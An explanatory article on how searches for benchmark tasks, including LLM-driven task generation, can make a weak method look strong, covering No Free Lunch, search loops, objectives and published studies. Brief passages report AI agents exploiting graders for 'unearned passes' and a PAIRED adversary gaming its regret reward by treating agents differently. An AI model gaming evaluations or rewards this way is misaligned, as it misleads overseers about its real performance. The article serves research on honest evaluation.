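# Searching for benchmark tasks that favour a chosen method: how LLM-driven task generation can inflate reported performance

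## What a benchmark comparison shows and how the choice of tasks can decide it

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods, which may be algorithms, trained models or systems built from them. The comparison usually includes a baseline, a known method that a new one has to beat. The result depends on the tasks as well as the methods, so someone who picks the tasks after seeing the scores can make a weak method look strong even if every reported score is accurate. Language models have made this selection easy to automate. A program can ask a model for new tasks, run the methods on them, keep the tasks that favour one method, and repeat.

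*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that the choice of datasets can be enough to make a poor method look good. The maintainers of this public collection of time series (sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats) invented a method that discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest by ordinary Euclidean distance. There is no good reason to do this, and the method performed poorly on the full archive. They then reported results for twenty datasets they had picked. The method beat the baseline on all twenty, and anyone who reran those comparisons would get the same numbers.

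### What "A beats B" claims

Benchmarks in their present form go back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, lost patience with grand promises about machine intelligence and moved its funding to narrow problems with public training data and unseen test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace this history in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* and name four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In one of their examples, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of test images that a model gets right.

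That score describes the model's performance on a particular set of images. People usually want to know how the model will do on the next image, and the score supports that inference only under certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three that are jointly sufficient: the test data are independent of the models, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough examples for the average to be close to its expected value.

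A comparison over many tasks needs the same inference, with tasks in place of images. The tasks are drawn from a task distribution, which is a rule, explicit or tacit, for how likely each possible task is to appear. The scheduling problems a hospital will face next year form one distribution, and the formulas a certain program can write form another. "A beats B" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution, because A may win on the hospital's problems and lose on the formulas.

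A little notation helps here. Call the method that somebody wants to show in a good light the target method, and every other method in the comparison a rival. On a task t,

margin(t) = target method's score on t − strongest rival's score on t,

where the strongest rival is whichever one scores best on t. With a single rival, "A beats B on average" is the claim that the mean of margin(t) over the task distribution is above zero.

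Suppose a family has 100 equally likely tasks, and the target method wins 30 of them by ten points each and loses the other 70 by ten points each. Its mean margin over the family is (30 × 10 − 70 × 10) / 100, or −4 points. A report that shows only twenty of the wins has a mean margin of +10. A report that shows all thirty has the same mean, so a longer list of tasks is no better evidence if the same rule picked them. The mean over winning tasks is positive for any method that wins at least one task, so readers can't use it to judge whether the mean over the family is positive. Random selection would almost never produce such a report, because twenty tasks drawn at random from the 100 would all be wins less than once in a trillion draws.

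The tasks no longer meet the conditions above. They depend on the methods, because they were kept or dropped based on the methods' scores, and they are not random draws from the family. Freiesleben and Zezulka allow some dependence between test data and models, with wider error bounds. That allowance suits model builders who learn a little from repeated scores on a fixed test set, but it is hard to see how it could cover a test set that someone assembled by looking at which method won.

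The choice of tasks can change how methods rank even when nobody is trying to favour one. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that choosing different benchmark tasks can significantly alter how algorithms compare. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) measured how well a subset of tasks reproduces the full benchmark's ranking of agents, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. With random subsets, the correlation could fall as low as 0.54. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) defines cherry-picking as selecting unrepresentative datasets, whether deliberately or at random, and found that the distortion can persist as the number of reported datasets grows.

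### The No Free Lunch theorem

How hard is it to find tasks on which a poor method wins? For optimisation, the search for the input that gives a function its lowest or highest value, a famous result bears on the question. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, took a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible costs. A problem f assigns a cost to every candidate. An algorithm examines one new candidate at a time and may use the costs it has already seen to choose the next. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of looks m, and any sequence of observed costs y, they proved that

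Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. It follows that any performance measure that depends only on the observed costs has the same average for both algorithms, provided every problem counts equally. Running time is outside the result. The intuition is that, in a uniform average over all problems, the costs already seen carry no information about the candidates still unseen, so no rule for choosing the next one has an advantage.

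Two boxes are enough to show how the choice of tasks can decide a comparison. Each box holds a 0 or a 1, which makes four possible problems. A method may open one box, and it succeeds if it finds a 1. Method A opens the left box and method B opens the right, so each succeeds on two of the four problems. A wins when only the left box holds a 1, B wins when only the right one does, and they tie on the other two problems. Anyone who wants to promote B can choose the problem where only the right box holds a 1.

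In this setting, a method that loses to a rival on some problems must beat it on others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the deliberately absurd example of an algorithm that climbs uphill when the goal is a low point. If one weights each win by its size, this algorithm still beats a sensible downhill algorithm on "as many" functions as it loses on. The fact that a method wins on some task is therefore very weak evidence in its favour.

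The balance holds only in total. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm could beat another by a wide margin on a few problems while losing to it narrowly on many others. A search for the largest margin would lead to those few problems.

The theorem relies on the uniform average, so it does not make all methods equal on the problems people actually have. Wolpert insists that nobody should read the theorems as an argument for using such an average. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it is used on. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities) have presumably produced algorithms that fit the instances its researchers care about.

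In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which the equality still holds for a smaller family of equally likely problems. Shuffling the costs among the candidates of any problem in the family must always produce another problem in the family. Practical families tend not to meet this condition. For instance, if there is a limit on how much the cost can change between neighbouring candidates, some shuffles will break it. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concluded that no such theorem holds outside a few extreme cases.

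Because of these limits, one method can be better than another on the problems that matter, which is what makes benchmarking worthwhile. The limits also mean that the theorem cannot guarantee a favourable task inside any particular practical family, since one method might be ahead everywhere in it, so someone has to search for such a task. A person who claims superiority still has to argue for a distribution that favours the method. Wolpert notes that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to determine which algorithm to use.

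Ono, Harada and Miura (2026), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, searched for tasks that favour a genetic algorithm over differential evolution. Both optimisers improve a population of candidate solutions over many rounds, but differential evolution is generally better at the kind of problem they used, minimising a continuous function without constraints. They had a language model write formulas to minimise, and kept those on which the genetic algorithm did best relative to differential evolution. Eight of ten searches ended with a formula on which all 20 runs of the genetic algorithm beat every run of differential evolution. A paper that reported only those eight formulas would show the generally weaker method winning every comparison.

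### Four ways a score can mislead

Benchmark scores go wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one fault can miss another entirely.

Test answers can leak into a model's training data, so that the model recalls them instead of working them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) had four public base models (models with only their initial training on text) keep writing past the end of their answers, and checked whether they produced other test questions and their solutions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When leaked examples were marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. Growing contamination also led OpenAI to recommend against SWE-bench Verified, a widely adopted coding benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*,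 2026).

An agent can also trick the grader. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call successes that do not demonstrate the skill under test "unearned passes", either because the agent exploited the evaluation or because the grader accepted faulty work. They audited 3,810 passing attempts and found that the rate of confirmed exploitation varied widely between model generations.

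Developers can tune a method to a benchmark's tasks without seeing the answers, for example by training it on close imitations. Scores then rise on those tasks, but the gains don't carry over to others of the same kind, which is called benchmark overfitting. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a test of this on 89 coding tasks and slightly altered versions of them. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered ones. Some of that gap could arise because the altered tasks are harder, but a similar drop in a second model is consistent with familiarity having helped on the originals.

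Finally, someone can choose tasks that suit the method, and a task search can automate this fault. It is a form of selective evaluation, which means deciding which tasks, rivals, metrics or results to report after seeing which of them favour the target method. This can happen even when the tasks are new to the method, the grader is sound, and every score accurately measures performance on its task. An audit for leaked answers would then find nothing. Altering the tasks slightly might not reveal the problem either, because a method that is good at one odd kind of problem will often be good at similar problems. The weakness shows up when the method is tested on ordinary tasks from the distribution the claim covers, provided nobody has filtered them by score.

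The faults can also occur together. A program that searches for tasks with large margins may find one with a broken grader and keep it because the margin is large.

### Honest and misleading uses of the same search

Ono and colleagues had a good reason to look for tasks that favour one optimiser. They write that a developer may want to know which features of a problem bring out an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses, in order to improve it and learn where it applies. They also searched for formulas that favour differential evolution over the genetic algorithm, and compared the two collections. The formulas that suited the genetic algorithm tended to be much steeper along some variables than along others. Twenty ordinary test functions might never have revealed this useful difference.

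Stress testing uses the same kind of search. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) presents a tool that searches for inputs on which a network controller built on a language model falls furthest short of the optimal solution. The network's operator first defines which inputs are allowed. The results describe bad cases, and the operator needs them because an average would hide those cases.

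Algorithm selection, or deciding which method to run on which problem, also depends on knowing which problems each method handles best. Wolpert suggests running algorithms on randomly chosen real-world problems and training a model on the results to predict how the algorithms will compare. Tasks found by a search could add detail about where one method stops outperforming another, but they could not replace the random sample, which ties the predictions to the distribution of real-world problems.

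Deliberately selecting benchmark tasks can be fair, depending on the aim. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for small sets of datasets that preserve the ranking of models on a full benchmark. In time series classification, five of 112 datasets were enough for a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. A search for tasks on which a chosen method wins by a large margin is not constrained to preserve that ranking and can reverse it.

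Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, describe a fine line between legitimate and questionable practice in studies that compare statistical methods on simulated data. Repeatedly changing the conditions can be part of learning how a method works, and in their view it becomes a problem mostly when researchers report only the simulations that match their hopes. A report on a task search can likewise make either of two similar claims. The first, "There are tasks of this kind on which A beats B by ten points", can be established by a single example found through the search. The second, "On tasks of this kind, A beats B by ten points", is about a distribution, so it needs a sample of tasks chosen without using the scores.

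A reader often cannot tell which of the two the evidence supports. Such a doubt prompted the demonstration with the truncated time series. It concerned a paper in which researchers tested their method on 48 "small-scale" datasets out of the 85 then in the archive. The choice may have been innocent, but an outsider could not tell whether the researchers had settled on those 48 before or after they computed any results.

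## How a search for favourable tasks works, step by step

A task search writes and tests tasks in a loop, and those that favour the target method most serve as raw material for new ones. The part of the loop that writes or changes tasks is the actor. The part that runs or judges the methods and returns a score is the critic. In outline:

```
choose the target, the rivals, the task format and the budget
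pool = empty
repeat until the budget runs out or the best J stops rising:
    task = actor(instructions, some tasks from the pool, their scores)
    if the task is invalid: discard it and ask again
    for every method m, target and rivals alike:
        S(m, task) = average score of m over several random seeds
    J(task) = S(target, task) - highest S(r, task) among the rivals r
    add the task to the pool, then keep the k tasks with the largest J
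return the pool
```

The search now tries to make the margin, J, as large as possible. Nothing in the loop changes the target method, so any rise in J comes from the tasks. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so running a method under several seeds shows how much its score depends on luck.

### The steps in order

Someone first chooses the method to favour and its rivals, and fixes the settings each will run with. The prompt given to the language model may or may not state which method to favour. Ono and colleagues, in their search for formulas that favour a genetic algorithm, used a prompt that asks for a problem on which that algorithm outperforms differential evolution. *Automatic Generation of Multi-Objective Optimization Benchmark Problems via Evolutionary Algorithms* (Onomura, Araki and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to problems with two conflicting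 objectives, such as low cost and high quality. Its prompt asks for a new problem and names no algorithm. The bias came entirely from which problems the loop kept, so a reader who saw only the prompt could not detect it.

The next step is to choose the form of a task, which limits what the search can reach. Ono and colleagues used a single line of Python with nine permitted operations. Template parameters are more restrictive. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) uses a spatial puzzle with settings such as board size and the types of move. A language model picks the values, and ordinary code turns them into puzzles with correct answers. A task can also be a program. In *ACEvo*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write code that turns random seeds into maps for route-planning problems, so each program defines a distribution of maps. *Game-Theoretic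 Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) likewise treats programs that generate problems and programs that solve them as two players in a game. Plain text is the least restrictive form, and Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) used it in *AutoBencher* to search over short descriptions of quiz topics.

The actor then writes the first tasks. Ono and colleagues started from one fixed formula and asked the model for nine more, showing it the earlier ones each time. A search can also start from kinds of problem on which the chosen method already does well. In *MOSAIC*, Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026) compared heuristics, which are quick rules for finding good but not necessarily optimal solutions. To generate tasks that favour one heuristic over another, they took their starting examples from the kinds of problem on which the favoured one already held the record.

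The search should discard invalid tasks before running the methods on them. Ono and colleagues tried each new formula on 1,000 random inputs and discarded it if any result was infinite or a complex number. Onomura and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and also rejected problems whose two goals did not conflict, which they could tell only after running the optimisers. Written tasks need other checks. In Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, the model that writes a question also tries to solve it, and the program that marks the answers has to run without errors.

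Every method then runs on the surviving task, ideally with the same computing budget and over several seeds. The critic turns the results into a score, and the loop decides what to keep. Ono and colleagues pooled ten old formulas with ten new ones and kept the best ten. A stricter rule of this kind can trap the search, because every small change to the current tasks may make them worse. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse task. That 2026 paper describes a search for practice questions, in which a changed question replaces the old one with probability

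min{1, exp((new score − old score) / 0.1)}.

The search always accepts an improvement. It accepts a drop of 0.1 in 37% of cases and a drop of 0.3 in about 5%.

The feedback the actor gets from each round varies a good deal between studies. Ono and colleagues showed the language model one or two surviving formulas and no scores, so survival was the only sign of success. Li and colleagues listed every earlier topic with the resulting accuracy. In *Environment Duels* (2026), a language model writes a task, receives measurements of how other models performed on it, and then writes one revised task.

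Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds, and Ono and colleagues used 20. Gungordu and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds for each direction of a comparison, but stopped early if the best margin had not improved for five rounds or if one heuristic's solution cost at least twice as much as the other's.

Gungordu and colleagues tested whether repeating the search helps, using maps of 50 cities and measuring the average difference between the best and worst of five standard heuristics. When a language model wrote the maps in a single call, the difference was 525 percentage points. A loop that made conventional random changes reached 551, and a loop that repeatedly applied a program written by the language model reached 744.

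These systems have different parts of the general scheme:

| System | Form of a task | What the loop rewards | What the language model sees next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | One-line formula | Target's rank against one rival | One or two surviving formulas |
| Gungordu and colleagues | Map or other problem instance | Cost ratio between two heuristics | Nothing, since it writes one program per direction |
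| Duan and colleagues | Program that generates maps | Distance from the best known solution | Written comments on earlier changes |
| Dsouza and colleagues | Template settings | Closeness to a requested accuracy | Summary of earlier settings and scores |
| Li and colleagues | Description of a quiz topic | Difficulty, spread of scores, unusual rankings | Earlier topics with accuracies |
| Dai and colleagues | Question, answer and marking program | Novel tasks that some model can solve | A parent task, three others, and a request for a harder, easier or new one |

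The searches that maximise one method's lead over another compare only two methods and don't report scores to the language model. Searches that do report results to the model have other aims. A single search could both maximise a lead and report results to the model, as the pseudocode above does.

### One task through three changes

An invented example shows how small edits to a task can turn the target method's loss into a large win. The task is to pack the most valuable load into a bag that holds 10 kg. The target method repeatedly packs the most valuable item that still fits. One rival packs items in order of value per kilogram, which usually works better. The other packs the lightest items first and breaks ties by value. The score is the value packed, as a percentage of the value of the best possible load. None of the methods involves chance, so one run of each is enough.

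The actor's first task has a 10 kg item worth 60 and two 5 kg items worth 50 and 45.

| Change to the task | Target | Value per kg | Lightest first | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 63 | 100 | 100 | −37 |
| Add a 1 kg item worth 1 | 63 | 100 | 54 | −37 |
| Raise the 1 kg item's value to 12 | 63 | 65 | 65 | −2 |
| Raise the 10 kg item's value to 110 | 100 | 56 | 56 | +44 |

At first, the target packs the heavy item and gets 60, while both rivals pack the two 5 kg items and get 95. Adding a 1 kg item hurts only the lightest-first rule, which packs the new item and then has room for just one of the 5 kg items. J does not change, because the other rival still finds the best load. A loop that required improvement at every step would discard this version, including the small item that the later versions depend on.

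Once the small item is worth 12, it also has the highest value per kilogram, so the stronger rival now packs it before the heavy item too. The last change makes the heavy item the best possible load on its own. The heavy item no longer fits when the rivals reach it, because both have already packed the 1 kg item.

The target wins the final task because one item fills the whole bag. Packing by value per kilogram never falls short of the best load by more than the value of a single item, so it would come very close with hundreds of small items. Readers told only that "our method scored 100, the strongest rival 56" would not learn that the gap depends on the size of the items.

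### Why the objective uses the strongest rival

J subtracts the maximum of the rivals' scores, so it is positive only if the target beats every rival on the task. If J subtracted their average score instead, the first change in the bag example would have raised it from −37 to −14, although the target was no closer to the best method. Adding a very weak rival to the comparison would also raise J if it used the average. With the maximum, adding a rival can only lower J or leave it unchanged.

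Results from Duan and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They compared their route-planning program with five others on standard 400-city problems, measuring how much longer each program's route was than the best known one. Theirs was 0.859% longer, which was 0.724 percentage points better than the weakest of the five and 0.129 better than their average, but 0.121 worse than the strongest. On 400-city problems from the generators they evolved alongside their program, it beat the strongest rival by 1.8 points. Their search rewarded difficulty and let the program adapt, so the choice of tasks alone does not explain this reversal.

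Taking the maximum over rivals can be too strict for some claims. For example, a target might score 80 on every task, while two rivals each score 100 on one half of the tasks and 0 on the other, with the halves reversed. The target has the best average, 80 against 50 for each rival, yet J is −20 on every task because one of the rivals always scores 100. J in effect compares the target with a method that always picks the best rival for each task. Someone who claims only that the target is the best single method should also report its margin over each rival separately.

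Even this strict objective depends on which rivals are included and how well they are set up. A well-known repair for packing by value per kilogram is to compare the resulting load with the single most valuable item that fits, and take the better of the two. On the final version of the bag task, the repaired rule packs the heavy item and scores 100, so J falls from +44 to 0. If the rivals included an exact solver, which always finds the best load, J could not be positive on any task. Anyone running the search honestly would need to count the solver's running time or explain why the solver was left out.

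Onomura and colleagues searched for problems that favour either of two optimisers, NSGA-II and MOEA/D. NSGA-II prefers one solution to another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. MOEA/D combines the goals into single weighted scores. When searching for problems that suit NSGA-II, they found one where the first goal's range was roughly ten times as wide as the second's. The first goal dominated MOEA/D's weighted scores, so MOEA/D neglected the second, which Onomura and colleagues call a well-known weakness. Rescaling both goals to a common range before combining them would remove much of MOEA/D's handicap, and probably much of NSGA-II's lead. The result is useful for understanding MOEA/D in the configuration they ran, but it is a poor basis for saying that NSGA-II is the better algorithm.

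Changing the metric can raise J just as easily. After the second change to the bag task, the target trails by 2 points on value. If the score were the share of the bag's capacity used, the target would get 100 and both rivals 60, a lead of 40. Onomura and colleagues used hypervolume, which for two goals is the area covered by the trade-offs an optimiser finds. On a problem that favoured MOEA/D, MOEA/D found more solutions in the middle of the range, where small improvements add a lot of area, while NSGA-II covered the extremes better. A metric that gave more weight to the extremes might have reversed the result.

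### Margins and ranks

Raw margins are also unreliable when the actor controls the units. If a task is to minimise a formula, multiplying the formula by 1,000 makes the difference between two methods 1,000 times as large without changing the problem, so a search on raw margins would reward the rescaling. The percentages in the bag example avoid this, as does the ratio Gungordu and colleagues used, which divides the objective value of one heuristic's solution by the other's.

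Ono and colleagues and Onomura and colleagues used ranks. Each ran both optimisers 20 times on a problem and ranked all 40 results from best to worst. Onomura and colleagues then took

rank score = sum of the rival's ranks − sum of the target's ranks.

The rank score is the number of pairings the target wins minus the number it loses, where each pairing compares one of its runs with one of the other method's. This is because a result's rank is one plus the number of results that beat it, and comparisons between runs of the same method add equally to both sums and cancel. With 20 runs each there are 400 pairings, so a perfect score is 400. Ono and colleagues used the target's share of the sum of all ranks, where lower is better and winning every pairing gives 210/820, or 0.256. They added a penalty when the target's best value fell below zero, to discourage formulas with no lowest point.

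Ranks measure how reliably one method wins, but not the size of its lead. Two of the problems that Onomura and colleagues present have the perfect score of 400. On one, the median hypervolumes were 0.9542 for the target and 0.9352 for the rival. On the other, they were 0.9494 and 0.9481, a lead about one-fifteenth as large. In one of the searches by Ono and colleagues, the genetic algorithm also won every comparison, although each optimiser's best value was 0.270 to three significant figures.

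Another of their formulas shows how far ranks and best results can diverge. The genetic algorithm's share of the ranks was 0.288, meaning it won about 374 of the 400 pairings. Its best run reached 0.0007, but the best run of differential evolution came much closer to zero, at 3.75 × 10⁻²¹. On this formula, the genetic algorithm is the better choice for someone who needs a dependable answer from one run, while differential evolution is better for someone who can do 20 runs and keep the best.

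The choice of objective also affects which tasks the search favours. A rank score stops rising once every run of the target method beats every run of the rival, whereas a raw margin continues to reward more extreme tasks. A claim based on either measure is easier to judge when both are reported.

### What a search of 200 tasks costs

The number of method runs is

tasks × methods × runs per method.

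Ono and colleagues evaluated 10 formulas in each of 20 rounds, or 200 tasks per search. They ran each of two optimisers 20 times on every task, so one search took 200 × 2 × 20 = 8,000 runs. Each run had a population of 50 candidate solutions and lasted 1,000 iterations, which required about 50,000 calculations of the formula. The whole search therefore required around 400 million calculations. They did ten searches in each direction, for a total of 160,000 runs. A second rival would have increased the runs per search from 8,000 to 12,000. Formulas that fail the validity check before any optimiser runs add nothing to these totals.

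Ordinary computers can handle this for short formulas, but it becomes more expensive when the methods are themselves language models or agents. Comparing three agents on 200 tasks, with five attempts per task for each agent, would take 3,000 attempts. At one dollar per attempt, the search would cost $3,000, not including any tests on fresh tasks.

Writing the tasks can cost less than running the methods on them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model invent tasks for another and reported a cost of about ten cents per task, or $20 for 200. In Gungordu and colleagues' system, the language model writes one program for each direction of a comparison, and that program then produces and alters all the maps. Running each method fewer times saves money but makes the scores noisier, so a search that keeps the tasks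 with the largest margins will keep more tasks on which the target method was merely lucky.

### Two meanings of "actor-critic"

The words actor and critic come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. There the actor is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The critic is a learned estimate of value, meaning the total reward to expect from a situation onwards. Suppose that the actor takes an action in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. A common form of the critic computes

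δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is its estimate and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the algorithm makes it more likely in future. The same δ corrects the critic's estimate. *EVOM* (2026) uses the term in this sense: it evolves pairs of neural networks, one for the policy and one for the value.

In a task search, the critic is often just code that runs the methods on a finished task and subtracts one score from another. It measures the result instead of predicting it, and it isn't trained during the search. The actor usually isn't either. Its parameters stay fixed, and only its prompt changes from round to round.

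Other work on language models uses the terms in ways that fall between these two. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic is a language model instructed to predict what will happen next and then comment on whether the last action was the best one. In *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), an actor and a critic choose settings for machine-learning models, and in the reported experiments a single language-model call does both jobs.

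None of the task generators in the table above is called actor-critic. Lu and colleagues use the terms scientist and subject, Dsouza and colleagues use designer and target model, and Li and colleagues use evaluator and candidate. This section borrows "actor" and "critic" as labels for the parts of its scheme. A system with a learned critic would be possible. *GAE* (2026) describes a similar system for evolving programs, in which a policy picks which change to make and two neural networks estimate how much each possible change is worth.

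A learned critic would save runs of the method by screening tasks with predictions, but the search might find tasks on which those predictions are wrong. Dsouza and colleagues tested a simple version. They asked language models for puzzle settings that would produce a requested accuracy, then chose among the suggestions either with a trained predictor or by running the model under test. With GPT-5 as the designer, the settings chosen by the predictor missed the requested accuracy by 22 points on arithmetic tasks, compared with 12 for those chosen by running the model. On airline customer-service tasks, the predictor did slightly better, missing by 17 points compared with 21. The uncertainty was wide in both cases, so the experiment does not show which approach is better, or that a predictor can be trusted without checking its choices against real runs.

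### The link to regret

The idea of choosing tasks by the gap between two methods predates language-model searches. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used it to train agents. Their method, PAIRED, has three learning programs. An adversary designs environments such as mazes, and two agents called the protagonist and the antagonist try to solve them. The adversary's reward is

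regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return,

where return means total reward. Strictly, regret is the gap between an agent's result and the best possible one, and the antagonist stands in for the best possible agent. With one rival, J has the same form. The target takes the antagonist's place and the rival takes the protagonist's.

Dennis and colleagues wanted to avoid two kinds of useless training task. Random mazes are rarely interesting, and an adversary rewarded only for making the protagonist fail will build mazes that can't be solved. If the adversary is rewarded for regret instead, it gets nothing for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It is rewarded only for a maze that one agent can solve and the other can't.

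This protection is weaker in a search for a favourable benchmark. A target that trails by 37 points has J = −37, and a task that no method solves has J = 0. A search that starts from a losing position may therefore drift towards tasks that no method solves, or that every method solves, because a tie scores higher than a loss. Dai and colleagues remove tasks that no model solves, and *Environment Duels* sends such tasks to an audit by a language model and a separate manual review.

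The larger difference is that PAIRED trains the protagonist on the tasks that expose its weaknesses, so the gap tends to close and the adversary has to find new tasks. The researchers then test the protagonist on environments they designed by hand. A benchmark search does not train the rival method on the tasks that expose its weaknesses, and it uses those same tasks as evidence against the rival.

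A regret estimate designed for training can be biased when used to compare two methods. To get a steadier training signal, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the protagonist's average result from the antagonist's best result over several attempts. If two identical agents each solve a maze half the time and get four attempts, the antagonist's best result will be a success about 94% of the time, while the protagonist's average is 50%. The expected gap is therefore 44 points, even though the agents are equally skilled. This bias may do little harm in training, but a benchmark comparison should score both methods' attempts in the same way.

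Systems that generate tasks for language models now commonly use regret, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) defines it the same way for generated questions. A recent variant, *SPADE* (2026), needs only one model. A designer writes a task and a hint, and its reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average without. On one audio task, the hint raised the score from 0.30 to 0.65, for a regret of 0.35. The designer could get the maximum reward with a task that tests nothing, such as asking for a secret word found only in the hint. A benchmark search has the same loophole if a task can give information to the target that its rivals lack.

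Something similar happened when Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. The adversary could change the resistance of the robot's joints while an agent was moving. It appeared to tell the two agents apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. The gap grew, but it no longer reflected a difference in skill on the same task. The researchers never established how the adversary could tell the agents apart. The agents may have come to move through different positions, which revealed which of them was in control.

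A task search can prevent this failure by finishing each task before any method runs on it and giving every method an identical copy. *Environment Duels* does this for its runs with and without the hint. In *SPADE*, the two sets of runs start from separate random seeds, so the layouts can differ, and the comparison is fair only when averaged over many runs.

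## What published task searches have found

Researchers were evolving test problems to separate two algorithms well before language models could write them. *Searching for a Practical Evidence of the No Free Lunch Theorems* (Oltean, 2021), which dates from about 2004, describes one such search. The theorems imply that blind guessing must beat any given optimiser on some problems. Oltean knew of no published example and set out to evolve one. The search ran two algorithms hundreds of times on each candidate function and scored the function by the difference between their average results.

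Oltean first tried short formulas in one variable, with three pairs of algorithms. For one pair, the search found a formula favouring each algorithm. For each of the other two pairs, it found a formula favouring one algorithm, but for the other algorithm it found only f(x) = 0, on which every method ties. Oltean then replaced the formulas with lookup tables that give an arbitrary value to each of 65,536 inputs. For every pair among 16 algorithms, the search found tables favouring each algorithm over the other, and the algorithm with the largest lead was one that in effect guesses at random. Short formulas can't express every function on those inputs, but lookup tables can, which is the setting of the No Free Lunch theorems. The form of a task therefore affects which methods a search can favour, although a table of arbitrary numbers may not resemble any problem people need to solve.

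Langdon and Poli (2007), in *Evolving Problems to Learn About Particle Swarm Optimizers and Other Search Algorithms*, evolved problems that exaggerate the difference in performance between two optimisers. They did this to diagnose the cause of the difference, which is often too small to explain on standard problems. The evolved problems were functions of two variables, which are easy to plot. Langdon and Poli compared four optimisers in pairs. One was particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of moving points, or particles, keeps turning towards the best places it has found.

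One of the evolved problems was a plain slope. A swarm of 100 particles reached the top in 11 rounds on average, and a swarm of 10 took 42. Each particle uses one evaluation per round, so the large swarm needed about 1,100 evaluations and the small one about 420. The small swarm is therefore cheaper if each evaluation costs money, but the large one finishes sooner if all its particles can run at once. On another problem, which had a false peak in the middle, the small swarm needed more than three times as many evaluations as the large one. On a third, swarms with a high speed limit succeeded in all 100 runs, while those with a low limit succeeded in 73. These results can help anyone setting up a particle swarm choose its size and speed limit.

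Langdon and Poli also took care that the set-up did not determine which optimiser won. One optimiser, CMA-ES, placed about 30% of its first points outside the permitted square, so after talking to Nikolaus Hansen, one of its inventors, they switched on an option that keeps the points inside. Someone who wanted a rival optimiser to look better could have left that option off and still reported accurate scores.

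### Fifteen scheduling algorithms, two at a time

Coleman and Krishnamachari (2024), in *Comparing Task Graph Scheduling Algorithms*, applied the idea to the practical problem of scheduling a program's jobs on a network of computers. Some jobs need the output of others, and the computers and the links between them differ in speed. A scheduling algorithm decides which computer runs each job and when, with the aim of finishing the last job as early as possible. Exact solutions take too long to compute for large cases, so people use heuristics, of which Coleman and Krishnamachari compared 15.

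Their search program, PISA, takes two algorithms at a time and looks for an instance with the largest possible value of

finishing time under A / finishing time under B.

Each search starts from a random chain of three to five jobs and a network of three to five computers. At each step it makes one random change, such as making a job longer, slowing a link, or adding a dependency between two jobs. It keeps every change that raises the ratio and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. It uses no language model. With the published settings, each search stops after 459 changes, so five searches for each of the 210 ordered pairs produce about 480,000 instances.

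For each of the 15 algorithms, the search found an instance on which it took at least twice as long as another algorithm, and for 10 of them, the gap was at least fivefold on some instance. For nearly every pair of algorithms, the search found instances that favoured each one over the other. In a few cases, one algorithm took more than 1,000 times as long as the other, and Coleman and Krishnamachari think the ratio in those cases could probably grow without limit. This may be partly because the search could push speeds and link strengths towards zero.

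These results compare algorithms in pairs. A scheduler that finishes five times sooner than one rival on some instance may still lose to the other thirteen there, so the pairwise table doesn't establish that each algorithm has an instance on which it beats the strongest rival, as a positive margin would require. The table does show how much freedom someone has when they can choose both the instance and the single rival.

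The same 15 algorithms looked much more alike on 16 ordinary datasets. For example, HEFT did slightly better than CPoP, another well-known algorithm, on a dataset of randomly generated parallel job chains. But Coleman and Krishnamachari present a small example in which weakening one computer's links makes HEFT lose to CPoP, and the generator behind that dataset could have produced an instance with the same structure. A person promoting CPoP could show this example and truthfully call it a parallel-chains problem.

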